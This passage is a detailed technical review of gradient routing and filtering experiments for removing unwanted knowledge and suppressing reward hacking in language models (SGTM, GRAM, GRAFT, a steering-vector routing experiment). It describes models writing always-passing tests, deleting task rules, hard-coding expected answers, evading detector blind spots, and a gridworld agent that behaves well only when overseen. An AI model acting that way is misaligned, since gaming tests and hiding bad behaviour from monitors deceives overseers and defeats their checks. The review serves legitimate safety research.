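This supports absorption, but the retain part's updates were only slightly larger for English than for the other language. The team suggests that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size. The measure is also relative, and the retain part holds about 97% of the parameters in each block, so a small relative change there can be a large absolute one. Because the model had seen perfect labels, the measurement does not show how much absorption occurs when labels are missing throughout training.

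### Relearning and false positives

Another way to check whether knowledge is really gone is to retrain the model on the subject and see how fast the knowledge returns. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
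| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Relearning the removed knowledge took seven times as long after SGTM, a form of gradient routing, as after RMU, an unlearning method. It took just as long after strict filtering and almost as long after weak filtering. Slow relearning is therefore not specific to routing. It seems to come from keeping the knowledge out of the main parameters in the first place, which filtering also does.

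SGTM's small lead over the weak filter did not last in a fairer comparison. When Shilov and colleagues started from a less trained filtered model, with general knowledge about equal to SGTM's, the two models needed about the same number of steps to relearn biology. SGTM's loss on biology even fell faster at first. They infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially.

These advantages all concern documents that should have been flagged but weren't. When a document is wrongly flagged, filtering discards it, while SGTM trains on it but lets it update only the forget part, which the team later deletes. Either way, the retain part learns nothing from it directly.

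Shilov and colleagues varied how much data the detector missed and how much it wrongly flagged in the bilingual experiment. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did whenever the detector missed some Spanish, especially when it caught between 40% and 80%. SGTM's loss on English was higher than filtering's across most of the range, although the gap narrowed as the detector got worse. So there is good evidence that SGTM helps with missed labels, but little evidence that it helps the model learn from useful data the detector wrongly flagged. For a detector like the biology classifier, with 44% precision, wrongly flagged data may be the bigger problem.

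### A larger test with half the labels

A newer method, GRAM, gives each of several subjects its own removable module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained it on web text, code and scientific papers to isolate virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model performed about as well as separately filtered models and did not forget the isolated subjects any better. Its advantage was that covering five combinations of subjects took a fifth of the training compute.

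Roland and colleagues then hid half the labels and trained 400-million-parameter models, with three runs per method. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. GRAM removed the unwanted subjects more effectively, scoring 0.60 on them compared with 0.85 for filtering, but it did slightly worse on everything else, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99. Training an adapter for each subject on top of a filtered model did no better than filtering at removing the unwanted subjects.

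In this experiment, labelled samples on the unwanted subjects still updated the core (GRAM's name for the retain part) about half the time, and unlabelled samples always did. The core therefore received more training on those subjects than the filtered model, yet it did worse on them once the team removed the modules. Shielding the core cannot explain this result. Either the modules had taken over much of the learning, as absorption predicts, or the core had come to depend on them.

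Roland and colleagues favour absorption as the explanation but have not tested it directly. They also had to change GRAM's architecture to get good results with missing labels, so some of its lead may come from tuning. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, describes the results as preliminary and says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

### The diamond and the ghost

Cloud and colleagues also tested routing in reinforcement learning, where a simpler use of the same labels performed almost as well. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 steps. The agent should go to the diamond, but the trainers can only sometimes tell which one it reached.

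Each of the two squares has an oversight flag, which is on with a fixed probability, such as 1%. If the flag is on, the trainers learn what was on the square. The agent can see the flags, so it can learn to behave well only where the trainers are checking. The table shows the rewards in training.

| Outcome | Routing | Plain training | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, flag on | +1 | +1 | +1 |
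| Ghost, flag on | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Either one, flag off | +1 | +1 | episode dropped |
| Neither reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient routing never penalises the agent for reaching the ghost. The agent has two expert modules and a gate that mixes them. When an episode is labelled, only one of the two experts learns from it: the diamond expert if the agent reached the diamond, or the ghost expert if it reached the ghost. The same labels also train the gate to choose the right expert. Both experts and the gate learn from unlabelled episodes. After training, the team sets the gate to use only the diamond expert.

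Plain training gives the agent a reason to go to the wrong square. Rewards shrink by 3% per step, so a ghost two steps away with its flag off is worth 0.97² = 0.94, while a diamond five steps away is worth 0.97⁵ = 0.86. By the end of training, the agent avoided ghosts when the flag was on and went to nearby ghosts when it was off. Routing did much better on the true objective, which counts every ghost as −1. With 5% oversight, it performed about as well as the other methods with 30%.

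Filtering failed to learn the right behaviour when oversight was below 40%, partly because it had few labels and partly because the episodes that survive the filter are a biased sample. Whether an episode has a label depends on where the agent went. Cloud and colleagues tried an idealised filter that had access to every outcome and kept a random sample of episodes. When this filter kept 10% of the episodes, its return eventually exceeded routing's by about 0.2, although it took three to four times as many steps to reach routing's level.

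Researchers later reran the comparison with the original code and noticed that plain training did well at first and then got worse. They held out some of the supervised episodes from training and used them to choose the best version of the agent from the whole run, a standard precaution called early stopping. With 1% oversight and eight seeds per method, this brought plain training close to routing. Much of routing's original lead therefore came from measuring the baseline at the end of training, after its performance had deteriorated.

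Early stopping reduced routing's lead but could not eliminate it, because routing's best performance during training was higher than anything plain training reached. Early stopping also uses up labels. If half of the supervised episodes are set aside, an agent with 1% oversight trains on only 0.5%, whereas routing can learn from all of them. The experimenters also chose the stopping rule's settings by hand for this comparison.

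Early stopping could also fail more seriously, because the held-out episodes are all supervised. An agent that behaves well only when the flag is on could score highly on them and still go to the ghost everywhere else. Early stopping worked in this small grid, where the decline was easy to see, but with a better learner the held-out episodes might not reveal the problem.

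## Which part of a routed reward-hacking fix does the work?

In reinforcement learning, gradient routing has so far reduced reward hacking more than simpler uses of the same detector flags, but only in small experiments, and nobody has established why. The most complete example is GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which Ward and colleagues published in October 2026. In their main test, the detector's flags and the deletable adapter together brought hacking below its starting level, but neither kept it low alone.

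### Detectors with systematic blind spots

Ward and colleagues built GRAFT for detectors that miss certain kinds of hack every time. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 and a flag subtracts 2. If the detector catches every kind of hack half the time, any hack earns 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 on average. Now suppose it always catches some kinds and never catches others. Its recall may still be 50%, but the kinds it never catches earn the full 1, so training favours them.

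In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when a detector catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns them more reward on average, further training can make the agents less safe because they get better at evading the detector.

Real detectors do seem to have such blind spots. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), researchers read 34 transcripts for each language model they used as a detector. The models often missed a hack when the user in the transcript had accepted the solution, and they tended to attribute degenerate code to poor engineering. A model in training could learn to exploit either tendency, unlike the random errors of the degraded detectors that Wong and colleagues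 tested.

### Where the labels enter

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two adapters of equal size to every layer, one to retain and one to forget. In Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. Each training step has four parts:

1. With both adapters on, the model answers problems from the environment where it can cheat.
2. With only the retain adapter on, it answers a smaller batch from an *anchor environment*, a similar task that offers no way to cheat.
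3. The detector flags some of the answers from the first batch.
4. Unflagged answers update both adapters, flagged answers update only the forget adapter, and anchor answers update only the retain adapter.

After training, the team deletes the forget adapter. The team includes anchor updates because the model would otherwise never be trained in the form people will use.

The flags affect each step in three ways. First, a mask multiplies a flagged answer's gradient by 0 in the retain adapter, which is called forced routing. Second, training doubles the answer's gradient in the forget adapter. An unflagged answer changes both adapters while a flagged one changes only the forget adapter, so without the doubling, training would encourage flagged hacks less than unflagged ones. The detector would then act as a mild penalty, which the team wanted to avoid.

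The third is the advantage calculation. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the average:

A_i = (R_i − average R of the unflagged answers) / (standard deviation of R over the whole group).

In the earlier example, the honest solution and the hack have reward 1 and the two failures have reward 0. If the detector flags the hack, the average of the other three is 1/3. Before the division, the retain adapter then learns from advantages of +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, the same values that filtering gives. With the usual average of 0.5, they would be +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so on balance training would push the retain adapter away from its own answers. Ward and colleagues found that this made the final model less stable.

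The retain adapter therefore receives almost the same direct updates as it would under filtering. Any benefit beyond filtering has to come from the forget adapter, which is active while the model writes its answers and while the training procedure computes each update.

Labels also influenced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The team tuned it separately for each main method, using the reward and the rate of flagged hacks, and GRAFT ended up with a third of the rate used in the penalty runs. The anchor environment is also a form of supervision, since somebody has to know that it offers no way to cheat.

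### Countdown-Code

The main experiment uses Qwen3-8B in an environment called Countdown-Code. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. It returns one file with its expression and another with the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the expression passes the test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The detector catches every always-passing test and nothing else.

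The team first fine-tuned the model to explore hacks more consistently. This base model hacked 4.7% of the time. The table shows the runs that help most to explain GRAFT's result.

| Run | Flags used in training | What it tests | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | no | what the reward teaches by itself | most answers |
| Anchor environment only | no | whether the extra coding practice is enough | none learned |
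| Reward penalty | yes | whether the flags are enough | about 26% |
| Both adapters, no routing | no | whether the adapters and the deletion are enough | about 22% |
| GRAFT | yes | the full method | 1.6% |

The penalised model stopped writing always-passing tests and instead learned to remove the rule about using each number once, a change its developers would not have noticed. Ward and colleagues ranked the models by reward minus twice the rate of detected hacks, which a developer could see. Excluding GRAFT, the top-ranked model was a penalised one that hacked 28% of the time.

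The unrouted run is the key control because it shares nearly everything with GRAFT. It has both adapters, the anchor updates and the low learning rate, and the team deletes the forget adapter at the end. It also solved as many problems as GRAFT. None of these shared features can explain why hacking was 22% in the unrouted run but 1.6% with GRAFT. They may well explain much of the fall from most answers to 22%, which happened without any labels. The comparison with the penalty is harder to interpret, since slower training might by itself delay the discovery of a hack.

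The unrouted run ignores the detector, so only the penalty run tests the detector's flags without a deletable adapter, and it still leaves 26%. A filter would have been a closer comparison because it gives the kept parameters nearly the same direct updates as routing does, but the team did not run one in this environment. The figures suggest a strong interaction between flags and routing, though a filter might have done better than the penalty.

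Anchor updates were not essential here. GRAFT hacked 1.6% of the time and solved 79.2% of problems with them, and hacked 0.4% of the time and solved 77.8% without them. The base model solved 60.2%. Training only in the anchor environment raised that just slightly, so most of GRAFT's improvement at the task came from training on the task.

GRAFT's lead over other methods also depended on how many of the problems allowed hacking. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both encourage hacking during training, the first with an instruction and the second with a steering vector, and withdraw the encouragement afterwards. When every problem allowed hacking, both methods reduced it less than GRAFT did, and their models solved fewer problems. When only half the problems allowed it, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures, without using the detector during training.

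### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with a filter in six simple environments, using SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. One environment is the game with "indeed". In another, the model should sort a list but can also earn reward by copying it unsorted. The detector catches an exact copy but not one with commas added. Half the prompts in each environment allow no hack.

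Penalties and filtering removed nearly all the hacks that the detector could catch but left high rates of the hacks it missed. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method, and before the deletion its model showed no preference for hacks that the detector misses. Since these runs used the same adapters and mostly the same settings, the comparison is the best evidence that routing adds something beyond the labels.

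The supervision was not quite equal, though. The team could not find good anchor environments for such simple tasks, so it reused the same environment and subtracted 2 from the reward of flagged answers. Of every 640 answers, 128 were anchor answers of this kind, so GRAFT itself included some training with a reward penalty.

That penalty does not seem to be responsible for removing the hacking, because hacking was about as low without anchor updates. But without them, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two environments and below the base model's in a third. In those three environments, routing kept hacking low, but the model needed anchor training to be useful.

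In a further experiment, the team replaced the penalised anchor answers with answers to prompts that allow no hack. GRAFT's final model never hacked, even with 16 ordinary answers for each anchor answer. But penalties left some hacking in five of the six environments, even when half the answers came from hack-free prompts. Ward and colleagues caution that the anchor answers might explain the gains on the intended task, because training on them often improved performance anyway.

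The team also weakened the detector so that it flagged each detectable hack with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1, and never flagged the undetectable kinds. GRAFT hacked less than the penalised model at every level, and even at 0.1 it often hacked much less than an untreated model, but it often did worse on the intended task. Forced routing alone does not easily explain this result. At 0.1, nine in ten detectable hacks update the retain adapter as if they were honest, so something must reduce what it learns from them. The experiment is not a pure test of routing, because GRAFT's anchor updates still penalised flagged answers.

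GRAFT can also fail if the detector catches the wrong kinds of hack. In three of the environments, the hacks involve adding words such as "indeed" and "actually". When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable words in the addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. GRAFT still worked in two other environments after a similar swap, which they attribute to the large share of hacks that stayed detectable there.

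The share of hacks that were detectable before training cannot explain the result in the swapped addition task. That share was at least 19%, and GRAFT succeeded in the "indeed" game with about a fifth. More likely, the model later settled on words that the detector missed, which left the forget adapter little to learn from. The choice of environments also matters for the other methods, because the team deliberately picked cases where penalties fail and did not measure how common such cases are.

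Leaving the reward unchanged can keep the model from learning to sort. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model could not easily tell which prompts allowed the hack, so it copied the list every time. It produced no sorted lists to learn from, so GRAFT had nothing to keep. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting worthwhile on some prompts.

### Learning from recorded hacks

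In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, without reinforcement learning, to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 331 tasks with exploitable graders. Half of the training records contained hacks. The team labelled a random fifth of those, so out of every 100 records, 10 were labelled hacks, 40 unlabelled hacks and 50 honest.

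The team tested each model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to beat the grader instead of doing the work. With this prompt, the results were striking:

| Model | Hacking when told to hack |
|---|---|
| GRAFT | 0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | about 30% |
| Oracle filtering (every hack removed) | about 30% |
| Both adapters, no routing | about 80% |

GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as oracle filtering did. Its labels covered only a fifth of the hacks, while the oracle's covered all of them, so better labels cannot explain the difference. But oracle filtering only keeps a model from learning new hacks and doesn't remove its existing ability to hack, which probably explains why the filtered model hacked about as often as the untrained one.

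GRAFT's model was less likely to hack than the model it started from, possibly because of overcorrection. While the forget adapter pushes towards hacking, the retain adapter may learn to push the other way to imitate the honest records. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave only the opposing push. Nobody has tested this explanation. Ward and colleagues point out that it isn't clearly desirable for a model to ignore an instruction to hack, and they offer the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

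Without the prompt, routing made no visible difference. Almost every method had a hack rate below about 5%, including the unrouted one, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. The exceptions were training on everything and filtering out only the labelled hacks. The filter left 40 hacks among the remaining 90 records. The unrouted run used no labels, so someone who tested only without the prompt could have credited routing with a result that deleting an adapter achieves by itself. The unrouted model's 80% hack rate with the prompt shows that it had learned to hack but did not do so unprompted.

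Each method had only one training run. GRAFT produced no hacks in 99 tasks, but the 90% confidence interval for its hack rate still extends to about 2.7%. That interval accounts only for variation from the choice of tasks, and a second training run could differ by more.

The random labels also made the test easier, because the labelled hacks were a fair sample of all hacks. Real detectors miss some kinds more than others. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agent's commentary from recorded hacks and left only its actions, a language-model detector's catch rate fell from 82% to 44%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest records. Rewriting the commentary to hide the intent also made detection worse, especially for hacks that resemble legitimate work.

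### Three explanations

Ward and colleagues suggest three ways in which GRAFT might limit what the retain adapter learns from hacks that the detector misses.

The first is that detected hacks make the model less likely to find others. A model that already earns full reward by writing an always-passing test gains little from finding another hack. Suppose 1 of 16 answers is an undetected hack with reward 1 and the other 15 are failures. The hack's advantage is then about 3.9. If ten of the failures become always-passing tests, ordinary GRPO reduces this to about 0.7. GRAFT reduces it only to 1.8, because flagged answers do not count towards its average, but the model also has fewer chances to find a new hack when many of its answers use the old one.

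Countdown-Code fits this account well. Before the deletion, GRAFT's model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers, and the other kinds of hack never spread. The penalty removed the incentive to write those tests, and the penalized model removed the rule about the numbers instead. If this is right, GRAFT succeeded in Countdown-Code largely by keeping the model on hacks that the detector could catch. The labels would then have been nearly complete for the hacks that occurred, so forced routing could handle them. Pre-emption cannot explain the Qwen3-32B result, where the training records were fixed in advance, or the toy environments where the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

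Another possibility is inoculation. If the forget adapter already makes a hack likely, further training on that hack changes the model little. When a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, the gradient on that word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it shrinks ninefold as *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Inoculation helps only if the forget adapter generalises from detected hacks to undetected ones.

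There is some evidence that deleting the forget adapter also reduces hacking outside the training environment. The team tested the Countdown-Code model on LeetCode problems with an editable test file. Before the deletion, it hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which it could not have practised in Countdown-Code. The deletion reduced this to 9.9%, close to the base model's 11.5%. But the tendency to hack was narrow, because in four of five other prompt formats that differed more from the original, the model hacked about as rarely as the base model even before the deletion.

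If inoculation alone explained GRAFT's success, a forget adapter trained in advance should work as well as one trained alongside the retain adapter. The team tested this with Qwen3-32B by training a forget adapter on the labelled hacks, freezing it, and then training the retain adapter on the remaining records. GRAFT did better with the same labels. The frozen adapter was a strong baseline, since the LessWrong post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that such adapters suppress unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompts do. However, each method was run only once, so the result is weak evidence against inoculation.

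Absorption has the least support here, though Shilov and colleagues favour it as the explanation for their Spanish and biology results. If absorption were at work, undetected hacks would mostly change the forget adapter. In exploratory toy experiments, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

One design choice does suggest that the adapters' structure matters. The team found that LoRA adapters confined hacking less well than adapters with their own internal neurons. If two adapters simply add changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the same weight matrix, the model computes with W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the loss L depends only on the sum. Then

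∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂

for every unflagged answer, so both adapters receive the same update and neither can absorb more than the other. LoRA restricts the form of the changes and so only approximates this case. A direct comparison of the two designs, with identical flags and measurements of where undetected hacks end up, would be a good test of absorption. The team mentions its finding without giving figures.

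### The missing placebo

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a run that flags the same number of answers at random while keeping the mask, the doubled updates and the altered average. The unrouted run can't substitute for such a run, because it drops all three features along with the labels. The run with the weakened detector can't either, because although the detector missed hacks at random, the flags it did give were still correct.

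If random flags left hacking in Countdown-Code near 22%, the information in the flags would be essential. If they brought it close to 1.6%, diverting any large share of the updates into a deletable adapter would be enough. The second outcome seems unlikely, because a general loss of learning should also have hurt the model's problem-solving, and GRAFT solved as many problems as the unrouted run. But that is an inference from a different control. Random flags also wouldn't show whether routing beats filtering in Countdown-Code. That would require testing a filter with the real flags.

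A placebo run would also have tested the effect of false alarms, because random flags fall on honest answers too. None of the experiments tested this. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that they used only small models and simple detectors. If a language-model judge flagged many honest solutions, deleting the forget adapter could remove some of the skill that the team had been trying to teach.

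## Why did an unrelated steering vector suppress reward hacking as well as the real one?

The unrelated vector worked because the training data contained a shortcut. A teacher had supplied most of the early cheating answers and the model had written the honest ones, so a router could separate the two by their source without recognising cheating. This was a small 2026 experiment that wassname, an independent researcher, posted on the forum LessWrong. Unlike the GRAFT experiments, it had a placebo arm, and the placebo's success led the researcher to discover the shortcut.

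### Replacing labels with a vector

Gradient routing normally needs someone to label part of the unwanted data. The researcher wanted to avoid labeling the model's own answers, since people may not be able to label a superhuman AI's work reliably. Instead, the researcher paired a cheating solution with a clean one for each of about 20 programming problems, ran both through the model, and took the average difference between the model's activations on the two as the hacking vector.

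During reinforcement learning, the router would compare each new answer with this vector. Answers that clearly resembled hacks would update a quarantine adapter (the forget part), and deleting that adapter before deployment should remove the hacking.

Making the pairs still takes supervision, but 20 pairs are much cheaper than a detector that reads every answer.

The plan also needs the vector to be precise, though this is wassname's own inference. Shilov and colleagues route only the samples that a classifier labels with confidence and treat the rest as unlabelled. Their method tolerates many missing labels, so wassname concentrated on avoiding wrong ones.

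### Vampires and werewolves

The researcher used Qwen3-4B and the run_tests() loophole from Wong and colleagues' benchmark, scaled down to one graphics card and about 32 answers per step. At that scale, a run would have taken over 40 hours. To cut this to 5 hours, the researcher added four ready-made hacks from a teacher to every batch for the first 30 steps. This made about 120 of the 960 answers in those steps hacks from the teacher.

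The table shows how often the models hacked after training. For the routed models, this is the rate with the quarantine adapter removed.

| Direction used for routing | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| None (no routing) | 0.323 |
| Hack minus clean solution | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random direction | 0.094 |

The third vector came from a contrast between vampires and werewolves, which has nothing to do with programming, yet it suppressed reward hacking just as well. Someone who had run only the conditions in the first two rows could have reported that a vector made from 20 pairs eliminates reward hacking.

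wassname traced this to the teacher. All the injected answers were hacks, and nobody had injected clean solutions to match. The router could therefore put the teacher's answers in quarantine and leave the model's own alone. In these runs that was nearly the same as sorting hacks from honest work, at least while the teacher was active.

### How an unrelated direction can sort answers

Suppose the router scores an answer by the dot product v·h, which measures how far the activations *h* point along a direction *v*. If the teacher's answers differ from the model's own by an average amount *d*, the average scores of the two groups differ by

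v·d.

This is zero only if *v* is exactly perpendicular to *d*. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically captures about a fiftieth of the difference (1/√2,500). If each group is tightly clustered, even that small a gap can separate some of the answers.

A vector made from real text usually does better than chance because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and many contrasts between texts pick up one of the high-variance directions. The researcher suggests that such a direction often reflects whatever the model learned most recently. Gradients can also distinguish texts regardless of their subject, because the model probably assigns lower probability to a teacher's wording than to its own, and unlikely words produce larger gradients.

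The random direction was a flawed control because it lay outside the adapter's subspace, the limited set of directions that the adapter can use, while the real vector and the vampire vector both lay inside it. The random direction could have done worse for that reason or because it had no meaning. A random direction drawn from inside the subspace would have been a fairer comparison.

Sorting by source doesn't explain everything either. The teacher stopped after step 30, and the model wrote all the hacks itself from then on, yet routing kept hacking near zero through step 60. Perhaps the quarantine adapter had already learned to hack from the teacher, and the other adapter learned little from the later hacks, as absorption or inoculation would predict. If so, part of the mechanism behind gradient routing was working in these runs, but it didn't need a vector that represented hacking.

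Splitting the adapter and deleting half of it may also have reduced hacking. In Ward and colleagues' GRAFT run without routing, hacking fell from most answers to 22%. The vampire table has no such run, so the fall in hacking from 0.323 to 0.094 with a random direction might have involved no useful sorting.

### How many answers lie behind the table?

Each evaluation used 32 prompts, so 0.094 appears to be 3 hacks in 32 answers, against 0 in 32 for the real vector. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models have the same hacking rate. With three hacks among 64 answers, the probability that all three belong to the random-direction model is

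(32 × 31 × 30) / (64 × 63 × 62) = 0.119.

Counting the opposite outcome as well doubles this to 0.24. On these numbers, the real vector did not reliably beat a random one.

The 0.323 in the first row cannot come from 32 answers, though, because ten hacks would give 0.313 and eleven would give 0.344. It fits 31 hacks in 96 answers, or three evaluations of 32. If the other rows also combine three evaluations, the model hacked in 9 of 96 answers with the random direction and in none with the real vector, and p drops to about 0.003.

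Even then, the 96 answers would not be independent. They might come from three training runs, or from three measurements of the same run, perhaps on the same prompts. A second training run could give quite different results, as the larger benchmark showed, and more answers from the first run would not reveal this.

The comparison with no routing is more reliable. Zero hacks in 32 against ten in 32 gives a p-value below 0.001, and the larger count lowers it further. So the routed models did hack less than the unrouted one, but the table contains no evidence that the vector's meaning mattered.

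The result also doesn't show that the two vectors were equally good. A model that hacks 9% of the time would still give 32 answers in a row without a hack about one time in twenty. Both vectors had also reached the lowest possible hacking rate, so the test could not have revealed a difference between them. A harder test was needed, in which the model wrote both the hacks and the honest solutions.

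### Can the vectors recognise hacks without the teacher?

For this test, wassname ran the training without the earlier confounds and saved the first checkpoint that had produced both a hack and a correct solution. The researcher then measured how well different vectors identified hacks among answers not used to make the vectors.

One kind of real vector was built from pairs that the researcher wrote by hand, and the other from pairs that the model wrote. The vampire vector again served as a placebo. The fourth vector, an "oracle", was built the same way from answers with their true labels, to find out how much a single direction could achieve with perfect information.

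The score was F-beta, which combines precision P and recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. The researcher chose β = 0.5, which favours precision. A vector with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.78, while one with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.55. The score also depends on how common hacks are. If a fifth of the answers are hacks, flagging every answer scores 0.24.

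Each row of the table is a place in the model where the researcher extracted vectors. The residual stream row uses the main set of activations that passes from layer to layer. The next row uses the gradients of the weights, and the last two use what the adapter computes from its input, after the matrix A and after both A and B.

| Place | Vampire placebo | Hand-written pairs | Model's own pairs | Oracle |
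|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Adapter, after A | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

None of the vectors made without true labels reached 0.5, even though the researcher gave them an advantage by trying many kinds of pairs, including philosophical ones, and keeping the coding pairs, which performed best. Full training runs then confirmed that the vectors were too imprecise for routing.

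In the gradients, the model's own pairs scored 0.44, only 0.07 above the placebo. The placebo, a vampire vector, scored 0.37, well above the hand-written pairs. This weakens the support that 0.44 seems to give the researcher's view that gradients carried the most signal. At the adapter's output, the model's own pairs beat the placebo by 0.25, so that is the more promising place to look for specific information about hacking, if any vector contained it. Without repeated runs, though, a gap of this size could still be an accident of the particular answers.

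The oracle scored 0.69, so even true labels did not produce a reliable classifier with this recipe. A classifier with 80% precision and 45% recall, for example, would get that score, and one in five of the answers it flagged would be honest. In the residual stream, using true labels instead of hand-written pairs closed about half the gap to a perfect score, so much of the problem there was that the pairs did not resemble the hacks and solutions the model produced in training.

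But another linear classifier might score above 0.69. In both adapter rows, the model's own pairs beat the oracle, so the oracle is not the best achievable direction. Its recipe compares average differences with their variability and does not search for the direction with the highest F-beta score. Wong and colleagues' linear probe, also trained on labelled hacks from this environment, caught 92% of hacks. We can't convert this into an F-beta score without the probe's precision, but it suggests that a better recipe could beat 0.69.

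### Starting without a teacher

Removing the teacher is harder in full training runs than in a classifier test, because a small model takes a long time to find the loophole by itself. One remedy is to inject honest solutions as well as hacks. The researcher's dataset, *vgrout leetcode teacher demos*, contains 215 hacks and 126 correct solutions, all checked against the real tests. Qwen3-8B wrote the correct solutions by rewording a reference answer, which keeps them fairly close to the smaller model's style.

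Balancing the data this way makes the shortcut less obvious but may not remove it. If another model wrote the hacks, a router could still sort the demonstrations by which model wrote them. The correct solutions also cover only 126 of the 215 problems, and the other 89 are presumably harder, so the router might learn to recognise difficult problems. The researcher adds that injecting solutions makes the mix of answers unlike that in ordinary training, where a small model mostly fails.

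Another remedy is to save a model just as it begins to hack and start every comparison from there. *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)* is such a checkpoint, saved after ten steps, when 6.6% of the training answers were hacks. A version from step 20 hacked about 84% of the time, too often to be a useful starting point. When all runs start from the same checkpoint, differences in the starting weights cannot explain why a real vector does better than a placebo, but chance still can, because the runs sample different answers afterwards.

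The checkpoint itself depended on supervision. Its warm-up used teacher demonstrations, and somebody had to recognise the first hack to know when to save the checkpoint. The researcher also points out that whatever the model learned before the checkpoint is in its main weights, so deleting an adapter cannot remove it.

### Two adapters and no router

Since the vectors were poor classifiers, wassname next removed the router. Every answer now updated both halves of an adapter, and the hacking vector influenced only their starting values. The quarantine half started in the direction of hacking and the other half in the opposite direction. If a hack is easier to learn in a half that already points towards hacking, absorption should concentrate it there. These runs used only the model's own answers, with no injected hacks.

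The trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both halves active. Resetting the quarantine half to its starting values reduced that rate to 0.195, a drop of 63%, and the model still solved 17.2% of problems. Ward and colleagues cite the experiment as concurrent work on routing without labels.

The most informative control reversed the signs, so that the half meant for deployment started in the direction of hacking. If the sign decides where the model learns to hack, resetting the other half should have removed mostly honest skill and left the hacking. Instead, the deployed model hacked at a rate of only 0.22 and solved 15% of problems.

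The intended sign reduced hacking by 0.025 more than the reversed sign did. If the reversed model also hacked at 0.529 before the reset, then 0.309 of the 0.334 drop, or 93%, occurred even with the sign reversed. The researcher sees some sign-specific effect in this control, but the evidence for it is weak. The intended sign's rates of 0.195 and 0.172 are consistent with 25 hacks and 22 solutions in 128 answers. At the same sample size, the reversed model would have 28 hacks and 19 solutions, and a difference of three answers in each count could easily be chance.

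The 63% may also mix two kinds of measurement. No whole number of answers out of 32 or 128 gives a rate of 0.529, so that rate probably comes from a different set of answers than the 0.195.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the sign to matter little. Each half of a LoRA adapter computes BAx from an input *x*. In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero and its first update is

ΔB = −ηδ(Ax)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and δ is the error signal at the adapter's output. If the second half starts with −A, its update is −ΔB. Its contribution to the model is then (−ΔB)(−A) = ΔB·A, exactly the same as the first half's. Both halves learn the same thing, and deleting either one removes half of it. The halves in this experiment had more elaborate starting values, so they need not have matched exactly, but flipping a sign is a weak way to make two adapters specialise.

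Removing half of a learned change could produce a drop of this size without any specialisation. Suppose a model starts with a 6.6% hacking rate, like the saved checkpoint, and training raises it to 52.9%. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), this is a rise from −2.65 to 0.12. If log-odds change in proportion to what the adapter has learned, removing half of the change leaves −1.27, or a hacking rate of 22%. The assumption is crude, so the exact match with the reversed model's rate is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a deletion can remove more than half of the hacking without being selective.

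The researcher's other starting methods don't answer this question, because those models kept the whole adapter. They show that the starting values don't prevent hacking when nothing is deleted. Those models also trained for 40 steps, while the runs with opposite signs trained for 30 and so had less time to learn to hack. The missing control is an adapter with two ordinary, randomly initialised halves, trained for 30 steps, with one half reset at the end. If it also hacked about 20% of the time, the hacking vector would have contributed nothing measurable.

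wassname calls the result a partial success, weaker than routing with labels, and asks readers to allow for the limited computing resources behind it. The negative finding about the vectors as classifiers is likewise limited to the vectors and the environment in the experiment. Better pairs might still work, but they would have to beat the vampires on answers that the model wrote itself.

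## When does a steering result depend on the chosen direction?

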